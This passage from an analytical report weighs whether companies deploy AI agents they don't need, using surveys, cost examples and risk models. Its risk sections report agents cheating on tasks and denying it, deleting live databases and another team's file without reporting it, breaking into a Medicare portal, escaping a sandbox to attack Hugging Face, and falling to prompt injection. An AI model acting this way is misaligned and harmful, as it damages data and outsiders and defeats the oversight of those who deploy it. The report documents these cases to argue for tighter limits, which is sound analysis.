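These surveys ask whether companies have agents, how widely they use them and sometimes how closely people supervise them. None asks whether a company tried a simpler system before it deployed an agent, so even truthful answers don't show whether a script would have done the job.

Pan and colleagues came closest to measuring unnecessary autonomy. They asked builders whether they had compared their system with a non-agentic solution, and 39% of those with deployed systems said yes. Another 26% said no alternative existed because their system did something new. The remaining 35% said alternatives might exist but they hadn't formally compared them. Unnecessary autonomy could easily go unnoticed in that last group, though a builder who skipped the comparison may still have made the right choice.

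Even the 39% may not have tested simpler software, because a comparison with human labour also counted. The interviews suggest that teams often judged agents against people. Most teams chose the most capable models regardless of price, because running them cost very little compared with the nurses or engineers they assisted. An agent that does an hour of an employee's work in five minutes easily passes that test, even though a workflow might do the same work in ten seconds.

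Comparing an agent with a simpler system can also be difficult. One team built an agent to answer employees' HR questions. It replaced a mixture of document searches, older software and manual procedures, so there was no single system to test it against. The team could measure how long a request took before and after, but that would not show whether any improvement came from the agent's freedom to choose its steps or from having a language model read the documents. To find out, the team would have had to build a fixed workflow around the same model and give it the same questions.

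## What do cancelled and failing projects show?

Few companies test a simpler system before they deploy an agent, so critics often look at what happens afterwards. Companies cancel many AI projects and are disappointed by others. However, one of the two best-known figures is a forecast and the other isn't about agents, and even an accurate cancellation rate wouldn't show how many agents were unnecessary. The reasons companies give for these failures are more informative, and several of the most common ones would have hurt a simpler system too.

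### Gartner's forecast

In June 2025, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Its analyst Anushree Verma said most projects were early experiments "mostly driven by hype", and she thought many uses didn't need an agent.

Verma also said that models at the time weren't mature enough to achieve complex business goals on their own. A better model could save a project that was too ambitious, but it wouldn't make an agent necessary for a task that a script can do. Gartner didn't say how much of its 40% was due to each problem. The complaint about weak models is also more out of date, because models have improved a lot since June 2025.

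Gartner's announcement contains no data on cancellations. Its only survey is a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, of whom 19% said their organisations had invested significantly in agents and 42% said they had invested conservatively. Only Gartner's clients can read the full report, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecast comes from a count of projects or from analysts' judgement. It is also unclear whether the 40% includes projects that start after June 2025. A project that starts in autumn 2027 would have little time to fail before the forecast period ends.

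Gartner had earlier predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a proof of concept by the end of 2025, according to APMdigest's *Gartner*. It gave the same three reasons, plus poor data quality. Gartner seems to expect agents to fail for much the same reasons as other AI, so the 40% forecast is weaker evidence about autonomy in particular.

There seems to be no public count of cancelled projects against which to check Gartner's forecast. DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026), which covers an August 2026 Gartner event in Japan, still presents the 40% as a prediction. The closest evidence is a July and August 2026 survey of 1,000 IT decision-makers in the UK, the US and Germany, commissioned by SnapLogic, which sells software for connecting applications and agents. *Most firms ditch agentic AI projects over unclear value* (Bacudo,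 2026) reports that 54% of the firms had abandoned agent projects because the business value was unclear. This figure isn't directly comparable with Gartner's, which is a share of projects, because a firm that dropped one project out of thirty counts the same as a firm that dropped them all.

### The 95% failure rate

The most famous measurement comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which reported that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI. Many news outlets described this as a finding that 95% of AI pilots fail.

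The report's own figures contradict that. It found that 60% of organisations had looked into custom or specialised AI tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully put one into production. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that about a quarter of those that did run one succeeded (5 ÷ 20).

The standard for success was also high. Users or executives had to describe a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that broke even would have counted as a failure. According to Wiblin, the effect had to appear within six months.

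Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) argues that the report never explains where its 95% figure came from. Wiblin thinks it came from 52 interviews. In that case, only about ten of the organisations had run a pilot, and two or three had succeeded. If three out of ten succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 60%.

*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) still cites the figure and gives the sample as 150 interviews and about 350 survey responses. Wiblin traces those numbers to the Fortune article that made the report famous, and says the report itself gives 52 interviews and 153 survey responses.

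Another problem with the 95% figure is that it covers custom generative AI tools, not agents. The report attributes the tools' failure largely to their inability to learn and remember, and it proposes agents as the remedy. Wiblin notes that its four authors were all working on agents. The figure is not proof that companies have too many agents, since the report argues that they need more.

In one of the report's cases, a law firm spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but one of its lawyers kept using ChatGPT for drafting because it gave better results. The firm had bought software that was more specialised than this lawyer needed, but not necessarily more autonomous.

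### What other surveys found

In November and December 2025, Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 leaders in infrastructure and operations, the people who keep companies' computer systems running. The leaders reported that 28% of their AI uses fully succeeded and met expectations for returns, 20% failed outright, and the other 52% fell in between.

In the same survey, 57% of leaders reported at least one failure. This is compatible with a 20% failure rate, because each additional use a leader tries is another chance to fail. At that rate, a leader who makes four independent attempts has a 59% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.8⁴).

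The survey covers AI in general, but it also indicates where agents fail. Leaders most often saw failures in automatic fault repair, "self-healing" infrastructure and agent-led workflow management. Gartner's Melanie Freeze said this usually happened when leaders expected more than the tools could reliably deliver in complex, unpredictable operations. A fixed script would probably do badly there too, so many of these failures seem to come from giving agents work that was too hard for them, rather than work that a rule could have done.

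S&P Global's 451 Research surveyed more than 1,000 people in North America and Europe in 2025 about AI in general, not agents specifically. It found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. On average, organisations scrapped 46% of projects between the proof of concept and broad adoption. CIO Dive (2025) reports that the main obstacles were cost, data privacy and security.

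In PwC's 2026 survey of 4,454 chief executives, 56% said that AI had brought neither higher revenue nor lower costs, and 12% said it had brought both. The question covered AI in general, not just agents, and a company that has yet to see a financial benefit from AI may never have cancelled a project.

Other surveys report much better results. The Algorithmic Bridge contrasts the 95% figure with an October 2025 report from the Wharton business school, in which 75% of enterprises had already seen a positive return on generative AI. Jitterbit, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,500 business leaders for *AI Workers Are Clocking In* (2026) and found that 78% of AI automation projects were already delivering value and only 2.5% had failed or lost money.

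| Survey | Subject | What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT NANDA, 2025 | Custom generative AI tools | Organisations without a marked and sustained gain, including those that never ran a pilot | 95% |
| S&P Global, 2025 | AI in general | Projects scrapped before broad adoption | 46% on average |
| Gartner, late 2025 | AI in infrastructure and operations | Uses that failed outright | 20% |
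| PwC, 2026 | AI in general | Chief executives who saw neither higher revenue nor lower costs | 56% |
| SnapLogic, 2026, reported by Bacudo | Agents | Firms that had abandoned projects over unclear value | 54% |
| Jitterbit, 2026 | AI automation | Projects that failed or lost money | 2.5% |

SnapLogic's 54% and Jitterbit's 2.5% could both be true, because the surveys asked different questions. For example, a firm with 28 projects, each with an independent 2.5% chance of failure, has a 51% chance of at least one failure. The gap between the two figures is therefore little evidence that either is wrong, though this calculation doesn't show that either is accurate.

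Projects that have not reached production may be unfinished rather than failed. Deloitte found that 25% of respondents had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into production, but 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months.

The 40% cancellation rate that Gartner forecasts for agents would hardly show that they are unusually bad investments, because ordinary IT projects also fail often. A 2024 RAND report cited estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail, about twice the rate for IT projects without AI, which would put the ordinary rate at around 40%. The comparison is rough, because a project can fail without being cancelled, and RAND was quoting other people's estimates. Its own evidence, according to Costa, came from interviews with 65 experts.

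### Why a cancellation rate can't reveal needless projects

Suppose Gartner's forecast comes true and companies cancel about 40% of agent projects. Call a project needless if its autonomy was unnecessary in the sense defined earlier. Here are three invented sets of 1,000 projects that all fit:

| Needless projects | Cancelled needless projects | Needed projects | Cancelled needed projects | Total cancelled |
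|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 (60%) | 900 | 342 (38%) | 402 |
| 600 | 300 (50%) | 400 | 100 (25%) | 400 |
| 500 | 150 (30%) | 500 | 250 (50%) | 400 |

In the first row, one project in ten is needless, and in the second, six in ten are. Someone who sees only the total can't tell these situations apart. If n is the share of needless projects, a the cancellation rate among them and b the rate among the rest, the total rate c is:

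c = na + (1 − n)b

A perfect survey of cancellations would supply c, but working out n also requires a and b, which nobody seems to have measured.

The third row shows that needless projects may be less likely to fail. An agent is often needless because its task is predictable, and agents tend to do predictable tasks well. For example, Gartner's infrastructure leaders had many of their AI successes in IT service management, where staff ask for help with problems such as passwords and software, and many of their failures in unpredictable operations. If companies react to failures by moving their agents to easier work, the cancellation rate could fall while the share of needless agents rises.

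### Which causes point to unneeded autonomy

A company's reason for cancelling an agent project is better evidence of whether it needed an agent than the cancellation itself. If a system with less autonomy would have avoided the problem, that suggests the agent was unnecessary.

| Reason for failure | Would less autonomy have helped? |
|---|---|
| Poor or missing data | Usually not, because a script needs correct data too |
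| Weak connections to other systems | Usually not |
| Staff who resist new tools | Usually not |
| A model too weak for unpredictable work | Only if a person took over the hard decisions |
| Missing skills | Sometimes, if the company already knows how to build workflows |
| Escalating costs | Yes, if the agent's loop or its supervision caused them |
| Inadequate risk controls | Often, because a system that can do less needs fewer controls |
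| Unclear business value | Only if a simpler system would have delivered the same benefit for less |
| An agent doing routine work | Yes |

Data problems are among the most common reasons that projects fail. In Gartner's survey, 38% of leaders said that poor or limited data had directly caused an AI project to fail. Fivetran's *The 2026 agentic AI readiness index* (2026), based on a survey of 400 data leaders, found that only 15% of enterprises had the data foundation to run agents securely and effectively at scale. Fivetran sells software for moving data, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Bad data would usually cause problems for the kettle shop's rule as well as its agent. But if the agent also reads courier notes and policy documents, errors in those can sometimes make it fail while the rule still works.

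Skills gaps and staff resistance are even weaker evidence about autonomy. In Gartner's survey, 38% of the leaders who had suffered setbacks said a lack of skills was still holding them back. In the MIT NANDA report, resistance to new tools was the most common barrier to expanding a pilot, but staff who won't use an agent may not use a new workflow either.

Costa, who works for the IT services company HCLTech, argues that such organisational problems matter far more than the quality of the model. In Costa's framework, a project has to pass six stages: choosing a model, connecting it to company systems, governance, redesigning the work, getting staff to use it, and producing measurable value. If 60% of the projects that reached each stage passed it, about 5% would pass all six (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05). This rate and Costa's own are illustrative, so they show how moderate losses at each stage can produce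 a high overall failure rate, but they don't measure what causes failure. The framework also doesn't require a company to ask whether a simpler system would be enough, so an unnecessary agent could pass all six stages.

Gartner's three reasons for expecting cancellations are all ambiguous. In SnapLogic's survey, 89% of firms had overspent on agents to some degree, and only 42% said they could accurately forecast their spending on AI and tokens. Agents take an unpredictable number of steps, which may explain part of this, but going over budget doesn't prove that a workflow would have been cheaper. A firm may have set the budget too low, as Uber perhaps did for its coding tools.

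Unclear value is the hardest reason to interpret, because it can mean that a project produced nothing or that nobody could show what it produced. In SnapLogic's survey, 48% of respondents struggled, or expected to struggle, to measure the return on agents. MIT NANDA reports that executives asked to divide an AI budget favoured sales and marketing, partly because results there are easy to show to a board. It also reports that automation in areas such as finance and operations often gave better returns. A company could therefore cancel a useful refund system and keep a less useful sales agent because the sales agent's results are easier to show.

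What a company did after cancelling an agent project would often show whether it had needed an agent. If it switched to a rule that worked as well and cost less, the agent was probably unnecessary. If it tried again with cleaner data or a better model and succeeded, the first failure was not evidence against using an agent. The clearest example so far of the first pattern is Vivint, which replaced only one step in its customer service agent with a fixed trigger. None of these surveys reports what replaced the cancelled projects.

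### Waste or healthy trial

Cancellations can be a sign of waste. Verma warned that hype can blind companies to the real cost and complexity of deploying agents at scale. A company that discovers those costs only after a year of work has spent a lot of money to learn what it might have learned from a few weeks of testing.

Cancelled projects can also be a sign that companies are experimenting sensibly. As the earlier calculation of a pilot's value showed, a trial that will probably fail can still be worth running if failure costs little. The S&P Global figures fit this reading fairly well. The share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42%, but the share with organisation-wide generative AI also rose, from 13% to 27%. Companies were apparently trying more AI projects, keeping some and dropping many.

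Telling the two apart requires knowing how much companies spent before they stopped. Suppose a company starts 100 projects that would each cost $500,000 to complete, then finishes 60 and cancels 40. If it cancels the 40 after spending $20,000 on each, they account for less than 3% of total spending. If it cancels them when they are finished, they account for 40%, although the cancellation rate is the same. Verma's remark that most projects were early experiments suggests that many cancellations would be cheap, but Gartner published no figures on this.

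A low cancellation rate may mean that companies are keeping projects they can't justify. Half of SnapLogic's respondents felt pressure to keep investing in agents even when the business case was hard to prove. This is some of the most direct evidence that pressure inside companies affects spending on agents, though it's unclear from the survey whether the pressure came from boards, vendors or competitors. Companies that give in to it will cancel fewer projects and waste more money. Companies with better controls may withdraw more agents because they notice more problems. Sinch (2026), which sells customer communications software, found that 74% of enterprises had withdrawn a live customer agent after a governance failure, rising to 81% among those with the most mature safeguards.

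### Needless agents that work

A list of failures also leaves out every needless agent that works. Suppose the kettle shop's clerk used to handle all 10,000 refund requests a year at $6 each, or $60,000 in total. The shop then introduces the agent described earlier, which costs $5,500 a year, including supervision and wrong refunds. The shop saves $54,500 a year, almost $10 for every dollar it spends on the agent, and the owner would report an excellent return in a survey. But the agent is still needless, because a rule, with the clerk handling the exceptions, would have cost $5,000.

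Surveys of returns, like surveys of failures, can't show whether a deployment was necessary. The 75% of enterprises with positive returns in the Wharton report may all have bought what they needed, or some may have automated work that a cheaper system could have done equally well.

Many companies don't even compare an agent's cost with the cost of what they did before. The market research firm IDC (2026) asked 107 people how their organisations measured the value of agentic features in their software. About half (50.5%) looked at the effect on revenue or costs, 70.1% at operational improvements, and 38.3% at how many people used the features. Counting users is particularly unhelpful for judging whether an agent is needed, because staff may use a needless one every day.

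Researchers could estimate the share of needless agents by randomly sampling both cancelled and surviving projects and testing a simpler system on the same tasks. Suppose companies cancel 40% of projects, and the tests show that 30% of the cancelled ones and 20% of the survivors were needless. The overall share is then 24% (0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 20%). If the researchers tested only the cancelled projects, they could only narrow the share to between 12% and 72%, because anywhere from none to all of the survivors might be needless.

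## How much risk does unnecessary autonomy add?

An unnecessary agent can work well for years and still expose its owner and others to harm that a script could not have caused. The added risk depends mainly on what the agent can access and how it behaves when a task gets difficult. It also depends on how many other companies run agents on the same model, because those agents may all fail together.

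### What an agent adds to the risk of a script

The kettle shop's refund rule can go wrong in only a few ways. If the programmer gets the date check wrong, the rule pays refunds on old orders, each for less than $100, until someone fixes the code. It can't write to a customer or pay out $5,000, because nobody wrote code for that.

An agent can combine its tools in ways nobody planned. That is how it settled the refund for the kettle the customer's son had bought, but it could also refund the wrong card or promise a customer something the shop doesn't offer. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and react to small changes in wording. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer opportunities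 to intervene when an agent fails.

The agent also needs passwords or keys that give it access to the shop's systems at any hour. The script has a key too, but it uses that key for one purpose, while the agent decides each time what to use its key for.

Outsiders can influence that decision. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes an attack in which someone puts instructions into material that an agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page. A customer could write in the email about the kettle that the manager has already approved a $900 refund. The model receives both the shop's instructions and the customer's email as text, and it may act on either.

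A workflow that reads customers' emails is exposed to the same trick. But if its model only answers yes, no or unclear, an attacker can at most cause a wrong answer, and the code can still block payments over $100. With an agent, the attacker may be able to trigger any of its tools.

An attacker can also keep trying, since a thousand emails cost almost nothing to send. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security start-up, includes a November 2026 competition to break the safeguards of 24 models. Contestants succeeded in 0.3% of attempts on the hardest model and 11.4% on the easiest. If attempts are independent, ten of them give an attacker a 3% chance of success against the hardest model and a 70% chance against the easiest, and a thousand give a 95% chance against the hardest. Gray Swan's competitions include other kinds of attack besides prompt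 injection, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a refund agent would face.

Finally, an agent's behaviour can change whenever it moves to a new model. The change is often for the better, but the shop has to retest the agent each time or trust that the new model will handle its money at least as carefully as the old one did.

The risk may be worth taking if the agent does something valuable. Suppose the agent adds a 1% yearly chance of an incident that costs $200,000, or $2,000 a year on average. In the earlier examples, the kettle shop's agent cost $5,500 a year, and the rule and clerk cost $5,000. The incident risk raises the agent's expected cost to $7,500, and the shop gets nothing in return for the extra $2,000. At the custom-furniture shop, where the rule and clerk cost $20,000, the same agent would still save $12,500 a year.

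### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), this includes tampering with how the work is scored, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

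The rates are the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. They range from 0.8% to 62.8% across 20 models:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
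| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates can differ widely between models from the same developer. On these tests, a company that moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have cut its agent's cheating rate by more than two-thirds, while moving from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 4 Hydrogen would have more than doubled it. Some of these gaps may be due to chance because there were so few scenarios. The true rate for Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

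Choosing the model that cheats least doesn't reduce every risk. Faisal reports that Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's but were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection.

Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to find out whether agents would cheat, so these rates don't measure how often incidents happen in real deployments. A refund agent on a model with a 4.1% rate won't necessarily mishandle 4.1% of refunds, and much of the cheating would do a real company little harm. But the tests show that some widely available models take shortcuts often enough for a company to plan for it.

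Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The models cheated by searching for published solutions or reading the answers from the test's infrastructure. Stern instructions that listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, instructions increased cheating in four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the infrastructure.

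Asking the agent afterwards whether it broke a rule is no safer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A shop that wants to be sure its agent never pays more than $100 should therefore put the limit in the payment code, where the model can't change it.

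### Three deletions

Some of the best-known incidents inside companies involve agents that deleted data. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

In April 2026, PocketOS, a software start-up, lost three months of customer data in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that a coding agent running on Claude Opus found an access key in the company's code during a routine task, used it to reach the production database, and deleted the database and the backups. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the founder, Jer Crane, blamed the makers of the tools, while many people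 online blamed Crane.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a third case, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season, so the show couldn't air.

It isn't clear that a script could have done the whole job in any of these cases. Lemkin was building an application, which no script can do, and agents have their best record in programming. If the television agent's job was to move or tidy files, a script with a fixed list of folders might have been enough, and it could not have deleted anything outside those folders.

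The two coding agents plainly didn't need the power to delete live data. They could have written code on a copy, with a person approving any changes to the live system, as Microsoft's engineers did when they tested an agent on .NET. The incidents are therefore better evidence that companies give agents too much access than that they use agents for the wrong tasks.

Crane's critics have a point, because a human contractor could have found the same key. But a contractor would probably have asked before using it to delete a database, and would have taken more than nine seconds. Companies have long relied on that hesitation to make up for careless security, and they can't count on an agent to hesitate.

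### The Medicare portal

Agents can also harm people who never chose to use them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, so this was not a failure by a business that had bought an agent.

The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then got the Medicare server to carry out instructions, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything.

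A script that downloaded the published tables would have stopped at the end of them, but the agent kept looking for other ways in. The same persistence makes an agent useful when a search by customer name finds nothing.

The direct harm seems to have been small, but Australian government security staff spent days confirming and repairing the weakness, and the government set up a taskforce and a review. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs, but the company didn't notify the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes a security researcher, Ax Sharma, who warned that other organisations should assume they can't see such behaviour in their own agents without dedicated monitoring. Few small firms would think to include that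 monitoring in the cost of a refund agent.

*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models also attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the AI Security Institute. Like the Medicare agent, these systems were under study, and the agents that companies buy usually have more safeguards and less freedom. The cases show that current models can attack outsiders when they have enough freedom, but not how often customers' agents do so.

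### From one agent to two hundred

A risk that may seem acceptable to one shop can make harm likely across many. Suppose 200 shops each run an agent they don't need, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of causing an incident in a given year. Together, the shops can expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 incidents a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A rule against unnecessary agents would avoid this risk, even though none of the 200 owners made an obviously reckless decision.

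Now suppose instead that all 200 agents run on one model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that someone discovers a flaw that strikes every one of them. The average is still two incidents a year (0.01 × 200). But 99 years in 100 pass without any, and in the other year there are 200 at once. If the shops split themselves evenly among four models with unrelated flaws, the result lies in between:

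| Source of the risk | Average incidents a year | Chance of any incident in a year | What a bad year looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate risks | 2 | 87% | Ten or more incidents, about once in 25,000 years |
| Four models, 50 agents on each | 2 | 3.9% | 50 incidents at once |
| One model for all 200 | 2 | 1% | 200 incidents at once |

Real agents face a mix of these risks. One shop's agent might fail because of a mistake in that shop's order data, which affects no other shop. But an email that misleads the agent in one shop may well work in every shop that uses the same model, and an attacker can send it to all of them in an afternoon. A faulty model update could also reach them all within days.

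The second pattern matters because many companies get their models from a few developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It does more damage than you would expect from the average, because help runs short when everyone needs it at once. A security firm that can assist three shops a week could easily handle two incidents a year, but would need more than a year to get through 200 that happened at once. Customers couldn't switch to a competitor either if its refunds had stopped too.

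Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, naming it after the way one disease can wipe out a field planted with a single crop. In their account, agents built on similar models share weaknesses to the same inputs, so adding a second agent to check the first gives less protection than a company might expect. That paper covers agents inside one organisation, but in their 2026 report they extend the analysis to agents from different organisations and warn of failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

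Financial regulators have a similar worry. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates their work internationally, warned that dependence on a few AI suppliers could make the financial system more fragile. It also warned that widespread use of the same models could lead firms to act alike.

Many agents have already misbehaved together in one test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on a hacking benchmark. Faisal reports that around 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. A risk estimate that treated those agents as independent would have been badly wrong.

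### Who pays for the damage

A company that bears only part of the harm from its agent will take more risk than it should. Suppose the kettle shop's agent saves $1,000 a year before counting incidents, and has a 1% yearly chance of an incident that costs $200,000. If $150,000 of that falls on customers whose details leak, the shop's expected loss is only $500 a year. The shop can therefore expect to gain $500 a year from the agent, while the shop and its customers together can expect to lose $1,000. Economists call the harm that falls on others an externality.

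When the shop joins the other 199 shops on the same model, it gives an attacker one more target and makes help scarcer for the others if the model fails for all of them. The shop also has no reason to take these effects into account, because they don't raise its own bill.

Liability law can correct this by making the company pay for the harm its agent does to others. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law leaves a gap, because an agent can't itself be held responsible and it may be unclear whether the developer or the deploying company is. The paper concludes that people should stay involved in decisions, partly so that someone is clearly accountable.

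That gap is narrower for a company's own customers. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A shop in the province that let an agent promise refunds could expect similar treatment. But the award was only a few hundred dollars, and many customers would never bring a claim over a purchase as small as a kettle.

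A European Union directive on product liability, also from 2024, covers software and makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. But it compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS's business customers would get little help from such a law and would have to rely on their contracts. Liability also does little when the company at fault can't pay. A shop with $100,000 in assets would lose no more in a $10 million disaster than in a $100,000 one.

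Insurance could put a price on the risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer that charged $2,000 more a year for an agent with payment powers would give the shop a reason to consider the rule again. But insurers find shared failures difficult. Suppose one insurer covers all 200 shops for incidents that cost it $100,000 each. Two claims a year come to $200,000, or $1,000 per shop, whether the risks are separate or shared. With separate risks, $1 million in reserve would almost always be enough. With a shared flaw, the insurer needs $20 million. If it costs 5% a year to keep that money available, the shared risk adds $5,000 to each shop's premium, compared with $250 for separate risks. (These figures are invented.)

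An insurer may prefer not to cover such a risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion makes a company bear more of its own losses, which should make it more careful if it knows about the exclusion. But it doesn't protect customers, who may go uncompensated after an incident if the company has neither insurance nor enough money to pay them.

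Governments have mostly acted after incidents. After the Medicare breach, Australia's prime minister ordered an urgent review, sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the police, and said the lessons would inform planned legislation. The government intends to introduce AI safety laws in 2027, according to Information Age.

### No more autonomy than the task needs

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job, to limit the damage from an accident or an attack. This computer security principle, called least privilege, suggests a companion principle of least autonomy for agents. A company would leave a decision to the model only if fixed code or a person couldn't make it as well for the same cost.

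One of the two principles limits an agent's privileges, and the other limits its autonomy. A refund agent that can only read orders has few privileges, but it may have a lot of autonomy in deciding which orders to read. PocketOS shows that a company needs to check privileges carefully, because an agent's real privileges include every key it can find, not just the ones someone meant to give it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to design systems so that a misled model can do little harm. A company that follows this advice assumes its agent will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and limits in advance how much the attacker could take.

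Gartner (2026) offers a more detailed scheme with four levels of autonomy. At the first level, an agent only reads data and answers the user who asked. At the second, it drafts or recommends, and people carry out any action. At the third, it acts after a person approves each action. At the fourth, it acts alone within set limits, while people review exceptions and overall results. Gartner recommends light controls for the first level, and continuous monitoring, quick ways to undo actions and automatic shut-offs for the fourth. It also warns against treating every agent as dangerous, since heavy restrictions on simple agents slow work down and encourage staff to build their own in secret.

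Human approval can be a weak safeguard because, as Gartner notes, people can stop checking properly when they are under time pressure or have already approved too many actions. It is also expensive. If a clerk at the kettle shop takes a third as long to approve a refund as to handle one, each approval costs $2, and 10,000 approvals a year cost $20,000. That is four times the combined cost of the rule and the clerk. An agent that is safe only with approval may therefore be unnecessary on cost alone.

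In the same May 2026 announcement, Gartner predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they find only after an incident. Gartner's earlier forecast was about cancelled projects, but the 40% here is a share of companies, so a company that demotes one of its fifty agents would be included. Gartner published no survey or incident count to support the prediction, and it sells advice on avoiding the outcome it predicts.

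As with cancelled projects, the total wouldn't show how many of the agents were unnecessary, because a company that makes its agent wait for approval may have found that the task needs judgement but the model's isn't good enough yet.

### Scripts and people fail too

Conventional software also carries risk, which critics of agents sometimes overlook. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, grounding flights and closing shops. The failure followed the same pattern as the shared flaw in the example above. A bug in a refund rule can likewise cause the same wrong payment thousands of times before anyone notices.

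People delete data too. HYCU, a backup company, identified more than 30 ways to destroy a code repository, and only five of them exist because of AI agents, according to *HYCU Found 30+ Ways to Destroy a Git Repo* (Smith, 2026). The count doesn't show how often each happens, though, and agents may make some of the older ways more likely.

Unnecessary autonomy is easiest to defend when the agent has little power, as many do. Most of the deployed systems researchers have examined work within fixed stages or under some human supervision, and some can't change any data. An unneeded agent that summarises meeting notes wastes a little money and could leak something confidential, but it can't transfer company funds. The added risk from such an agent may be too small to affect the decision whether to deploy it.

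Measured losses may also be small overall. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it has a reason to look hard for such cases. Even so, 188 is not many for a technology in such wide use. If companies ran a million agents over the period and these were the only incidents, about 1 agent in 5,300 caused one. If companies disclosed only one incident in fifty, the figure would be 1 in 106, close to the 1% in the example. Nobody knows the number of agents or the share of incidents disclosed well enough to choose between these estimates.

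Incident reports are good evidence of how agents fail. Before PocketOS, a security team might have dismissed the idea that an agent would find a stray key and use it to delete the backups. But the reports are poor evidence of how often agents fail, because companies seldom publicise their mistakes, journalists prefer dramatic ones, and some incidents go undetected, as the Medicare breach did for weeks, even at a company with OpenAI's resources. The reports also almost never include a comparison with what a script would have done with the same task.

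A company can't learn much from its own clean record either. An agent with a 1% yearly risk of an incident has a 97% chance of running for three years without one, so three clean years are weak evidence that an agent is safe. It takes about 300 years of clean operation to be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 1%. If the risks are independent, 200 companies can reach that total in a year and a half by pooling their records. Pooling doesn't help with a flaw that would affect all 200 agents at once, because a year without incidents across 200 agents on the same model counts as only one year of evidence about such a flaw.
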